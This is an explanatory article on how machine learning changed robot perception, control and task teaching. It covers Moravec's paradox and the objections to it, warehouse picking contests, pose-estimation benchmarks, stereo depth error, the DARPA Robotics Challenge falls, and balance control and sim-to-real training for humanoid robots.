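# Perception, control and task teaching in robotics: the old limits and what machine learning changed

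## What a robot must do, and the claim to be tested

A robot is a machine that gathers information through sensors, uses it to compute a movement, and carries out that movement with motors. Factories have used robot arms since the 1960s, chiefly to weld, paint and assemble, and an arm on a production line can repeat one motion precisely for years. For most of that time, though, robots could not pick a mug out of a pile of dishes, which a small child can do. They could not reliably recognise and locate objects, could not handle them delicately, and could not learn a job from a demonstration. Over the past fifteen years, engineers have worked on all three limits with machine learning, in which a program improves by adjusting itself to data.

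### Sense, decide, move

Every robot runs a loop in which it senses, decides and moves, often many times a second. For example, a robot arm beside a full sink might have to put one mug on the drying rack.

Sensing begins with a camera image, which is a grid of coloured dots. The software has to work out which dots belong to the mug, though a plate hides half of it and the wet glaze reflects the ceiling lamp. It must then find the mug's *pose*, its position and orientation, which takes six numbers. Three give the location (left or right, near or far, high or low) and three give the rotation (tipped forward, tilted sideways, turned about its own axis). If the height is off by two centimetres, the gripper hits the rim or misses the mug.

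A robot decides what to do using its *policy*, the rule that turns what it senses into its next movement. Engineers used to write policies by hand. Today a policy is usually a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values that are set during training. At the sink, the policy has to choose whether to grip the handle or the rim, move the plate if it is in the way, and steer the arm around the tap.

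Then the motors turn the joints and the fingers close. Roboticists call this part of the work *manipulation*: grasping, moving or changing objects, rather than moving the robot itself across a floor. Contact adds uncertainty that a better camera does not remove. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that pushes a bottle across a table with the same force and in the same way every time (Popular Science, *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks*, 2024). The bottle stops somewhere slightly different each time, partly because of microscopic bumps in the table. A wet mug slides between rubber fingers just as unpredictably. People correct their movements as they go, and a robot has to do the same, so the loop must keep running after the fingers have touched the mug.

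A robot can learn a policy from data in two main ways. In *imitation learning*, a person steers the arm through the job many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training adjusts the network until, given similar images, it reproduces the person's movements. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot works by trial and error, and training adjusts the network to collect more of a numerical reward, which might add a point for a mug on the rack and subtract one for a broken plate.

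The second method is an old idea in robotics. Hans Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, imagined a kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef. Its program would give each possible action a number for how desirable it was. A "pain" routine would lower the numbers of the actions taken just before a collision, and a "pleasure" routine would raise the numbers of those taken just before a job well done, so the robot would gradually switch to its other hand. Moravec tentatively expected such robots between 2010 and 2020.

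### How factories avoided the hard parts

Industry got useful work out of robots long before any of this existed, by arranging the arm's surroundings to suit it. Suppose a pottery wants a robot to move mugs from a production line into boxes. Engineers build a tray with a mug-shaped recess, so that every mug stops at the same spot with its handle facing the same way. A device that holds a part in a known place is called a *fixture*. A technician steers the arm once to each position it needs and saves those positions, and the arm then replays them. The six numbers of the mug's pose never change, so the arm needs no camera. Every mug is dry, empty and identical, so a grip that works on one will work on the rest. The only part of the sense-decide-move loop left is a switch that detects the tray's arrival.

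This works very well, but only in some settings. In 1991 Moravec listed spray painting, spot welding cars and assembling electronics among the few profitable uses of robots, which then cost as much as houses. Mobile robots had the same limitation. Moravec reported in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that most driverless factory carts at the turn of the century followed signal-emitting wires under the concrete floor. Laying the wires cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and fixed the routes, so the carts paid off only in large and exceptionally stable plants. A later generation steered by bar codes and walls instead, but someone had to tune the program for each stretch of each route. Most buyers gave up when they learned that people who could do this were scarce and expensive. Buyers also wanted about six months between mistakes, and sent back robots that ran perfectly for a month and then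 got stuck in a corner or rolled over an employee's foot.

Fixtures can't help with jobs where nobody can arrange the world in advance, or where doing so isn't worth the money. Homes are the plainest case, since the sink holds a different pile every evening, and warehouses with mixed goods are another. Popular Science quoted Fumiya Iida, a roboticist at Cambridge, as saying that an Amazon order might be a pillow, a book, a hat or a bicycle, and that a person knows without thinking how hard to squeeze each one. Amazon's Sparrow picking arm did well within narrow limits in 2024 but reportedly struggled when it had to pick particular items. Robots have improved since, but in September 2026 Steve Newman's *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) still listed picking an object out of a crowded scene, and knowing where to grasp it, among the unsolved problems.

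The method fails on cloth for a different reason. Six numbers fully specify the position and orientation of a rigid mug, but a dropped shirt can lie in any number of shapes, and it changes shape as soon as the fingers touch it. For small batches, the problem is cost. If the fixtures and programming for a part cost $50,000, that adds ten cents to each part over half a million parts, but $100 to each over five hundred, at which point a person is cheaper. A robot that could look at a part, pick it up and learn the job from a few demonstrations would avoid most of that $50,000. The commercial case for learned robot policies rests largely on this saving.

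### Moravec's paradox

Early robots failed outside such arrangements, which surprised the people who built them. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it would be difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

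By 1965 programs were proving theorems and solving calculus problems. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. The gap remained in 1991, when two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could have built only a complicated and unreliable machine to move the pieces.

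Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for both. People don't notice these skills because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old, and it feels hard because people do it badly.

He also tried to measure the difference. He compared the retina's known circuits with computer vision programs, estimated that matching one human retina took a billion computations a second, and extrapolated to ten trillion for the whole brain. By this estimate, an ordinary computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. The whole-brain figure is uncertain. In 2000 he put it about ten times higher and called the extrapolation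 risky.

Moravec concluded that robots were held back mostly by slow computers. In 2000 he thought that machines running about five billion instructions a second might become the first general-purpose robots, able to do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010. Ordinary computers reached that speed in time, but the robots did not follow. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, now has raw processing power in the same range as a human brain's. Slow computers certainly held robots back in 1980, but they were not the only obstacle.

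Erdil's candidate explanation is the brain's algorithms, and his essay is the more careful version of the evolutionary story. The brain has around 100 trillion connections. The human genome has about three billion letters, or under a gigabyte, which is far too little to store the strength of each connection. Evolution therefore cannot have encoded motor skill in the brain the way training encodes a policy in a network. It could improve the brain's learning procedure and layout, and it would have done so most for abilities that are both very old and important for survival, such as seeing and moving. Age alone doesn't give people an advantage over machines, since basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

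Erdil adds that the paradox is surprising because people judge a skill easy when everybody is about equally good at it, which is the result of long natural selection. He predicted in December 2024 that AI would take over much of mathematics, software engineering and research before it replaced car mechanics, plumbers or surgeons. That order has held so far. Newman wrote in September 2026 that nearly all visible progress in AI was in work done on a computer, while physical AI was still mostly confined to test facilities and demo videos.

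### The objection that researchers chose the evidence

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has ever tested it. A test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the two against each other. He says AI researchers ignore most of these tasks. Tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, don't interest them. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, give them no progress to discuss. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

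A made-up example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI, so knowing that a task is easy for people doesn't help predict whether it is easy for AI. But if we drop the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI, and the paradox appears to hold without exception.

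An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, raises the same objection but concludes more mildly that how hard a task is for people has little to do with how hard it is for computers. A commenter there gave what may be the best explanation. Human ability covers only a narrow band on any scale of difficulty, and the band sits in a different place for each kind of problem, very high for recognising objects and very low for manipulating symbols. At any given time, a computer is usually far above the band or far below it. Moravec's million-fold differences in both directions are consistent with this.

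Narayanan's objection refutes the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It is much weaker against what Moravec wrote, which compared tests and board games with an infant's perception and mobility. Several readers of AI as Normal Technology made similar replies, and one of them noted that the claim was never meant to be exhaustive. Regardless of how researchers chose their problems, the robots of the 1970s took hours to pick up blocks.

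Moravec's paradox is not a reliable forecast. Narayanan notes that computer vision used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for AI, until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but researchers had lacked suitable chips. Narayanan warns people not to take comfort in the idea that robotics will stay hard. His other claim, that reasoning in open fields such as science is nowhere near solved, has held up less well. Eight months later, Newman described AI models as making great strides in reasoning and planning.

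Narayanan also proposes a better dividing line, which suits robots well, between closed domains, where a complete set of rules fixes what can happen, and open ones. Each of the 64 squares on a chessboard has 13 possible contents (six kinds of piece in two colours, or nothing), so four bits per square, or 32 bytes in all, can describe the position. For ten dishes in a sink, the poses alone take sixty numbers, and a fuller description would include shapes, weights, grease and water. A fixture makes part of the physical world more like a chessboard, and a robot arm performs well inside it.

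### Three questions

The claim to be tested is that machine learning has made robots able to work in the rest of the physical world, and that their numbers will therefore grow very fast. Versions of this claim are decades old. In 2000, Moravec described a spiral in which gains in capability, sales, manufacturing quality and cost effectiveness would drive one another. Gill Pratt (2015), in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, thought that deep learning, together with robots that share data and computing over a network, could set off a "virtuous cycle of explosive growth". Newman describes the current version, widespread in San Francisco's AI circles, which holds that humanoid robots will soon do all physical work, including building more robots, and that the economy will grow explosively.

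Companies make similarly large predictions. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that humanoids could eventually bring Tesla $30 trillion in revenue, according to Gulf Today's *Tech gurus say human-like robots are next big thing* (2025). The chief executive of the robot maker Figure, quoted by the sceptical roboticist Rodney Brooks, sees a choice between millions of specialised robot types and one humanoid that can do millions of tasks. One design for everything would mean mass production, falling prices and no fixtures. Pratt, now head of the Toyota Research Institute, sounds more cautious than he did in 2015. He sees robot "brains" improving but warns about their reasoning, scarce data and hype, according to the institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*.

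The claim runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Were recognition, control and teaching the limits that mattered?
2. Has learning removed them?
3. If so, does rapid expansion follow?

There are competing explanations for what limits robots. Moravec's customers complained about installation costs and monthly breakdowns. Newman points to the hand, which in people has roughly two dozen ways to bend and some 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match the human hand on one measure, but none matches it overall. The tiny sensors in robot fingertips also do not yet stand up to heavy use, and even a perfect control policy would not fix that.

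Testing whether learning has removed the limits requires measuring how often robots succeed, and videos are poor evidence of that. Newman warns that a video may show the one attempt in a hundred that worked, or a scene that somebody arranged to suit the robot. An arm's success at clearing the sink it trained on is also weak evidence that it can clear a different one.

Expansion could stall even if the robots work. Narayanan gives the examples of electric power, which took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo began testing them on public roads more than 15 years ago, and lawmakers are only now taking notice of them. Software that runs on existing phones and computers can spread faster, but someone has to build, buy, install and repair each robot.

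## Recognising and locating objects

Unless a fixture holds a mug in a known position, a robot has to find the mug before handling it. For decades, robots could find only objects that an engineer had described in advance. The engineer made a 3D model of the mug, and software tried to fit the model to each new camera image in four steps.

The robot first took an image of the scene. Many robots also used a depth camera, which projects an infrared pattern onto the scene and computes distances from how the pattern shifts. A program then computed *features*, lists of numbers that describe small patches of the image. People designed the formulas by hand so that the numbers would stay the same when the object moved. SIFT, a widely used kind of feature, records the directions in which brightness changes within a patch, relative to the patch's main direction, so the numbers barely change when a mug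 lies on its side.

In the third step the program compared these numbers with the ones stored for the mug. Each match linked a point in the image to a point on the 3D model. In the last step the program used these matches to work out the mug's pose. Three correct matches narrow the pose to at most four candidates, and a fourth usually shows which one is right. There were always some wrong matches, so the program tried many small random sets of matches and kept the pose that agreed with the most others.

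A plain white mug has no pattern to match, so engineers also used shape. *Point-pair features*, which date from 2010, describe two points on a surface by four numbers: the distance between them and three angles that show how the surface tilts at each point. The program makes a table of such pairs from the object's 3D model, looks up pairs from the depth image, and counts each match as a vote for a pose.

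These methods broke easily. A plate that covers half the mug hides half its features, and the other dishes add hundreds of false ones. On a shiny glaze, many of the strongest features are reflections, which slide across the surface as the camera moves. A drinking glass shows the pattern of whatever is behind it, and infrared light can pass through it, so the depth camera measures the counter instead. If nobody had made a model of an object, the program could not find it.

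### The Amazon Picking Challenge

A robot competition that Amazon backed from 2015 to 2017 shows how far these methods got. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the first round, in which each robot had 20 minutes to take twelve products off a warehouse shelf. The organisers had announced the 25 possible products beforehand and told each robot which ones were in which bin, but about half of the 26 teams scored nothing. The winners, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct products and one wrong one. MIT came second with seven, and the third-placed team picked three. The best robot worked at about 30 picks an hour with a 16% failure rate, while a person picks about 400 products an hour.

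In a survey afterwards, the teams ranked perception as the hardest part, slightly ahead of grasping. Sixteen teams had identified products by colour, ten had matched image features to a stored model, and eight had matched depth data to a stored 3D model. Differences that a shopper would ignore caused trouble. The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, the stacked cups had a different colour on the outside, and the crayon boxes came in two designs. The organisers let teams choose which version to face, a choice a warehouse would not have. Most of the sensors failed on a pencil cup made of black wire mesh. One team gave up on recognising products inside the bin. Its robot pulled something out, identified it, and put it back if it was the wrong product. The team finished with four correct picks and three wrong ones.

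The robot that won the 2016 Amazon Picking Challenge, from Delft in the Netherlands, used a neural network to find products and then fitted stored 3D models to the depth data. It handled about 100 items an hour, and its builders thought faster motion and computing could raise that by 50%. But *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) still described handling varied objects in cluttered spaces as an open problem.

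In 2017 Amazon made stored models much less useful in its contest, because half the items in each run were new and teams saw them only 45 minutes before the start. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) describes the robot that won. In the final it put away 14 of 16 items and then picked all nine it attempted, taking 27 minutes in total. That is about 51 items an hour, slower than Delft's robot but on a harder task.

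Cartman used a neural network to label every pixel of the image with the item it belonged to, which is called *segmentation*. The robot then chose a grasp from the visible surface of the right item, without using a 3D model. The team first trained the network on about 200 pictures of cluttered scenes containing the 40 known items. When the new items arrived, the team photographed each in seven positions, and software cut out the items and labelled them. This took about seven minutes, and the network then trained on the new pictures until shortly before the run. Morrison and colleagues argue that segmentation works better than model fitting for items that bend or are partly covered by others.

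The network's accuracy fell steadily as the number of items in the scene rose. The infrared depth camera gave poor readings on some black or reflective items, so for those the robot switched to a cruder method that relied on the colour image.

### What deep learning changed

Cartman's neural network built on research into classifying photographs. In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network that got about 15% wrong, while the best rival, which used hand-designed features, got 26% wrong. The network learned its own features from 1.2 million labelled photographs. By 2015 networks made fewer errors on this test than a person who had practised for it.

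Roboticists benefited because the learned features carried over to other tasks. An engineer could take a network already trained on ImageNet and adjust it with a few hundred pictures of warehouse goods. The outputs also became more useful for robots. A category label for a whole photograph doesn't give the position of an object a gripper must reach, but a detector draws a box around each object, and a segmentation network marks its outline.

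For several years these networks could find only the categories on a fixed list. Researchers then trained them on images paired with text, so that a user could type "the blue mug behind the plate" and get a box or an outline. *HiFi-CS* (2024) explains how a robot turns such a phrase into a grasp. The software outlines the named object and combines outlines from several camera views into a *point cloud*, a set of 3D points on the object's surface. Four numbers then describe a simple grasp, three for the gripper's position and one for its rotation around its own axis. Two research robots, OK-Robot and MOKA, used off-the-shelf detectors of this kind without anyone having to photograph each object beforehand.

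*GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small network, built at the Chinese carmaker XPeng with several universities, that points at things and draws boxes around them. In a comparison with 44 other models on 34 tests, it averaged 73.7%, slightly above the 71.5% of OpenAI's far larger GPT-6 Astra. The gap was wider for drawing boxes on images packed with objects, where it scored 74.5 against Astra's 65.0. Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model of about the same size as the new network, scored 14.0. This score drops when a model misses objects, invents them or draws the boxes loosely.

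Both leading models scored much lower on tiny objects in drone photographs, at 40.4 and 37.1. Astra scored higher at pointing to a place from a spatial description, at 85.9 against 75.5. Ordinary objects in ordinary pictures are now easy to find by name, but small or crowded objects are harder to find.

### How far away is the mug?

A flat box around an object in a photograph does not tell a robot how far to reach. In *BOP-Refer*, Hodan, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested 17 leading models on single photographs of everyday and industrial objects. Given a phrase such as "the biggest mug", the models had to draw a flat box around the object and, separately, a 3D box in real-world units. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best at both, scoring 72.6% on the flat boxes and 12.4% on the 3D boxes, even though the 3D scoring accepted looser matches.

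The 3D boxes usually lined up with the object in the picture but were often too near or too far by more than the object's own size. In a single photograph, a small mug close to the camera looks the same as a large mug farther away. People judge the distance by knowing how big mugs usually are, and Hodan and colleagues conclude that the models do not yet do so reliably. But robots rarely depend on a single photograph, because they can carry depth cameras or two cameras side by side.

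Even two cameras leave an error that matters for grasping. The mug appears in slightly different places in the left and right images, and this shift, the *disparity*, is larger for nearer objects. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $d$ the disparity in pixels, then the distance to the mug is

$$z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

With a focal length of 600 pixels and cameras 5 cm apart, a mug one metre away shifts by 30 pixels. A small disparity error $\Delta d$ changes the computed distance by about

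$$\Delta z \approx \frac{z^2\,\Delta d}{fB}.$$

If the software misjudges the shift by half a pixel, the error is 0.5 / (600 × 0.05) metres, or about 17 mm. A mug's handle is only about a centimetre thick, so fingers that stop 17 mm short will miss it.

The depth error grows with the square of the distance, from about 4 mm at half a metre to 67 mm at two metres. This is one reason to mount a camera on the robot's wrist, as Cartman's team did. Placing the cameras 10 cm apart would halve the error, but more spots would be visible to only one camera. On a blank white mug, the matching error would probably be more than half a pixel, because the software has no pattern to line up.

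Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says in the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet* that even with a stereo camera, a robot can't accurately map where everything is. A small position error can make it hit and break a wine glass. Goldberg says people make up for such errors by closing their fingers around an object so that it can't escape, whatever its exact position.

### Pose for objects never seen before

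Robots that place parts precisely need all six numbers of the pose, and researchers have measured progress in estimating them with BOP (2025), the Benchmark for 6D Object Pose Estimation, which has run public contests since 2017. Its core test covers seven collections of images, and methods receive a list of the objects in each picture. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of objects whose pose a method gets right, averaged over strict and loose tolerances. One of the measures it combines allows errors from 5% to 50% of the object's width, or 6 mm to 6 cm for a 12 cm mug, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of grasps would work.

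The table shows selected entries from BOP's leaderboard for objects that methods could train on and from BOP's leaderboard for new objects.

| Method | Entered | What it works from | Score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original point-pair features | 2019 | 3D model, depth only | 0.487 | 7.7 |
| Improved point-pair features | 2019 | 3D model, depth only | 0.569 | 3.2 |
| GPose2023 | 2023 | training on the same objects | 0.856 | 2.7 |
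| Flose | March 2026 | training on the same objects | 0.865 | 1.8 |
| GenFlow | 2023 | 3D model of a new object | 0.674 | 34.6 |
| FreeZeV2.1 | 2024 | 3D model of a new object | 0.821 | 24.9 |
| WAPR.v2.1 | February 2026 | 3D model of a new object | 0.806 | 0.7 |
| WAPR.v2 | March 2026 | 3D model of a new object | 0.845 | 50.8 |

Learned methods first beat hand-designed ones on familiar objects, where scores have barely changed since 2023. Most of the gain since then has been on new objects, where scores are now nearly as high as on familiar ones. A new object is one the method has never trained on, but it still receives a 3D model of the object and up to five minutes on one graphics chip to prepare. That suits factories, which usually have engineering drawings of their parts, but not kitchens, and in 2024 BOP added contests that provide reference images instead of a 3D model.

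The most accurate method for new objects takes 51 seconds per image, whereas a person who picks 400 items an hour takes nine seconds per item. A version that scores only 0.04 lower takes under a second. Depth data also helps. The best complete entry for new objects that used only colour images scored 0.682, far below the methods that used depth.

Average scores hide lower accuracy in harder scenes. WAPR.v2 scored 0.961 on a collection of objects under changing light, but 0.735 on bins of jumbled objects that cover one another. Outside the core test, methods must also identify which objects are present. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025) found that this detection stage was the main bottleneck for new objects, with accuracy 35% lower than for familiar ones.

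Industrial parts are harder still because they are often shiny, nearly identical and heaped in a bin. In BOP's test of such parts, the best method working from one view scored 0.702 in under a second. A method that combined several views scored 0.841 but took more than six minutes per image. Both methods had trained on the parts. For parts a method had not trained on, BOP's best score in November 2025 for only finding them in the image was 0.579.

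*Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose* (2025) reports that when teams in a 2025 bin-picking contest applied a standard detector directly, it confused parts with one another, missed small ones and found parts that weren't there. The winners added several fixes, including a separate detector for each type of part and a step that combined camera views.

Glass and polished metal still cause failures for the same physical reasons as in 2015. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TRICKY 2025 HouseCat6D Object Pose Estimation Challenge with Specular and Transparent Surfaces*, call these materials a critical limitation of existing systems and ran a contest devoted to them. R6D (2025), a yearly workshop on object pose, lists heavy occlusion (objects hiding one another), reflections, clutter and symmetry as the problems that industrial robots still face. Symmetry is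 a problem because a cup without a handle, for example, looks the same from every side, so no single rotation is correct.

### Policies that skip the object model

Many newer robots use policies that turn camera images directly into movements without computing an object's pose. Whatever a policy has learned about objects stays inside the network. *Figure's Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes a humanoid robot that folds towels this way. It picks towels from a mixed pile, traces an edge with its thumb to find a corner, and puts back extra towels if it has grabbed more than one. Figure says the policy has no explicit representation of the towel, because such representations are brittle for something that keeps changing shape. The company had earlier used the same network to turn packages over, and changed only the training data to teach it to fold laundry.

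The approach needs no model of the object, so it can handle cloth and other soft things. The policy also receives camera images while the hand moves, so it can correct the motion as the fingers approach the handle. A robot that computes a pose once and then reaches blindly will miss by the full 17 mm. Touch sensors can help with the last few millimetres.

Engineers lose a way to check the robot's perception when a single network turns pixels into movement. If a robot with a pose estimator misses the mug, an engineer can compare the estimate with the mug's true position and tell whether the camera software or the arm was at fault. With a single network, engineers can't make that distinction or measure how accurately the policy locates things. They can only measure how often it finishes the job. Figure published videos of the folding but no success rate.

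Yu and colleagues found a partial way round this. They changed only the part of the policy that processes images, kept the part that produces movements and its training data the same, and compared success rates in two physics simulators. On a simulated humanoid, GroundingPI succeeded 28.75% of the time with half of the demonstrations, slightly more than the best rival did with three quarters of them (27.75%). Better image processing therefore reduced the need for human demonstrations, which are expensive to collect.

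The best image network tested did not make the robot robust. On 50 tabletop tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, the policy using it succeeded in 66.2% of attempts when trained on varied scenes. When trained only on tidy scenes and tested on the same tasks with clutter and with different lighting, textures, table heights and instruction wording, it succeeded in 17.6%. With the next-best image network, the figure was 14.1%. Perception may not explain the whole drop, because a different table height changes the movement required as well as what the robot sees.

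### Testing perception with questions

Several recent benchmarks test machine vision by asking questions about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, covering 20 basic skills. In one, the model counts the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it lists the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four closely related versions, so one lucky answer doesn't count for much.

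The Google team gave the test to 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, those five averaged 85.8%, and one of the other models scored 18.6%. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, which suggests that they misread the image and then reasoned correctly from the wrong facts.

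The 73% figure needs some care because the test collects known weak spots and is not a fair sample of pictures. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is a useful second source because its makers chose 2,876 questions for being easy for people, and they also found consistent weaknesses in the models.

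These results bear on robots because many robot policies are built on similar image-and-language networks. A robot that has to clear only the empty mugs will fail if it cannot tell which ones are steaming, however well it grasps. But a model could answer every question correctly and still place the handle 17 mm too far away, because the questions need answers in words, not distances in millimetres. A robot whose model does poorly on the test may also still succeed, because it can do things the test rules out, such as moving its camera, looking behind the plate, or lifting the mug to check it, as one team's robot did in 2015.

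## Balance and walking

A legged robot has to keep balancing even to stand still. An arm bolted to a factory floor can stop halfway through a movement, but a two-legged robot that stops at the wrong moment falls over. Since about 2019, policies trained in simulators have overtaken the balance controllers that engineers spent decades writing by hand.

Arms and legs share the same low-level part, joint feedback. A sensor measures the joint's angle $q$, and the motor applies a torque $\tau$ that grows with the distance to the desired angle $q^*$, minus a damping term that keeps the joint from overshooting:

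$$\tau = k_p\,(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot q.$$

The constants $k_p$ and $k_d$ set how stiff and how damped the joint is. This controller and a planned path, which lists the desired joint angles at each moment, are nearly all the pottery's arm needs. They aren't enough for walking, because nothing holds the feet to the ground. The robot can tip over even when every joint is at exactly its planned angle.

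### The falling pendulum

Classical controllers therefore also manage where the robot presses on the ground. The ground pushes up on the soles at many points, and the average position of these pushes, weighted by their force, is the *centre of pressure*, or pressure point. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, derives how it controls balance. If the body stays at one height and its rotation doesn't change, then

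$$\ddot x = \frac{g}{z}\,(x - p),$$

where $x$ is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, $p$ is the pressure point, $z$ is the height of the centre of mass above the ground and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A body slightly ahead of its pressure point accelerates forward, which puts it further ahead, so it accelerates more. An upside-down pendulum falls in the same way.

The growing part of the error is proportional to $e^{t/T}$, with $T = \sqrt{z/g}$. At a height $z$ of 0.8 m, $T$ is 0.29 seconds, and this part doubles about every 0.2 seconds ($T \ln 2$). A robot that starts at rest with its body 1 cm ahead of the pressure point will be about 17 cm ahead one second later if the pressure point doesn't move.

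The robot can keep its balance by moving the pressure point. Pressing down with the toes moves $p$ ahead of the body, which slows the body. But the ground can only push on the feet, so $p$ cannot leave the area that the feet enclose. If the toes reach 10 cm ahead of the body, the strongest braking is 9.8 / 0.8 × 0.1, or about 1.2 metres per second squared. That is enough to stop a body moving forward at up to 0.35 metres per second. If a shove makes the body move faster than that, the robot has to take a step.

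Honda's humanoid ASIMO and many later robots walked by planning in stages. Software chose the footsteps, then a path for the body that kept the center of pressure inside the feet, then the joint angles to produce both. Tedrake notes that this splits a very hard problem into manageable ones but has drawbacks. The footstep planner leaves out forces, so it tends to choose cautious steps, and the body planner doesn't account for how far each joint can bend or how hard it can push.

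### The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, publicly tested these methods in 2015 with a contest that imitated a disaster site. Robots had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs. They carried their own power, and Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* describes how the organisers deliberately degraded the radio link to the operators. Only three of the 23 teams finished all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report.

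Most of the humanoids at the DARPA Robotics Challenge fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* One robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it came off the rough terrain. A software bug that extensive testing had missed helped cause a fall on the stairs. All top six teams made serious operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Small differences from the practice course, such as a slightly longer drill bit, were enough to cause trouble.

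In these cases, the robots mostly pushed or pulled themselves over because the floor, a door frame or a drill differed slightly from what their plans specified. The pendulum equation was not at fault, and Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast to control. Their own team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, showed that a cautious classical controller could keep a robot upright. Its robot froze whenever an alarm detected an unexpected force, which gave the operator time to step in. The team was the only one to attempt every task without a fall or a physical rescue, according to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. But its first run finished only about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit.

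The contest also exposed a weakness in the method. During a single step, the heel lands, the foot goes flat and the toe pushes off. Each change of contact changed the equations the controller was solving, so its commands could jump. Programmers avoided extra contacts because they added more of these changes. No robot in the finals held a stair railing or put a hand on a wall, although this would have made balancing easier.

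### Training in a simulator

Reinforcement learning does not need a person to list the contacts in advance. Its trial and error would take weeks or months on a real robot and could break it, so researchers train the policy in a physics simulator and then run it on hardware. This is called *simulation-to-reality transfer*.

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Amazon researchers Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) run thousands of copies of a humanoid model at once on a graphics card, all using the same policy. Many times a second, the policy receives the robot's state and a commanded speed, and outputs a desired angle for every joint. Ordinary joint feedback, retained from classical control, then turns the angles into torques.

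Seo and colleagues use fewer than ten reward terms, while earlier projects often used more than 20. The main one rewards the robot for moving and turning at the commanded speed. Others reward it for not falling and for lifting its feet, and penalise a tilted torso, crossed feet, odd postures and jerky commands. An attempt ends as soon as anything but a foot touches the ground. The penalties start small and grow during training, so that the robot can find some way of walking before it has to walk neatly. One command in five is to stand still, because otherwise the robot would learn to march on the spot.

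The researchers also deliberately vary the simulator's floor friction, the robot's mass, the strength of its joint feedback and the delay before a command takes effect. They train the simulated robot on flat and rough ground and shove it every few seconds. Training takes 15 minutes on one gaming graphics card, and the resulting policies ran on two real robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. When tests on a real robot reveal an error in the simulator, the engineers correct it and train again, which is why short training times matter so much.

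Varying the simulator is called *domain randomisation*. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, wrote its goal as a formula. Let $\mu$ stand for one setting of the physics (a friction, a mass, a delay and so on), drawn from a range of settings $\rho$. Let $R(\pi,\mu)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ expects to collect in one attempt under that setting. In this simplified notation, training looks for

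$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\big[R(\pi,\mu)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the settings, so the best policy is the one with the highest average reward, regardless of its reward in any single setting.

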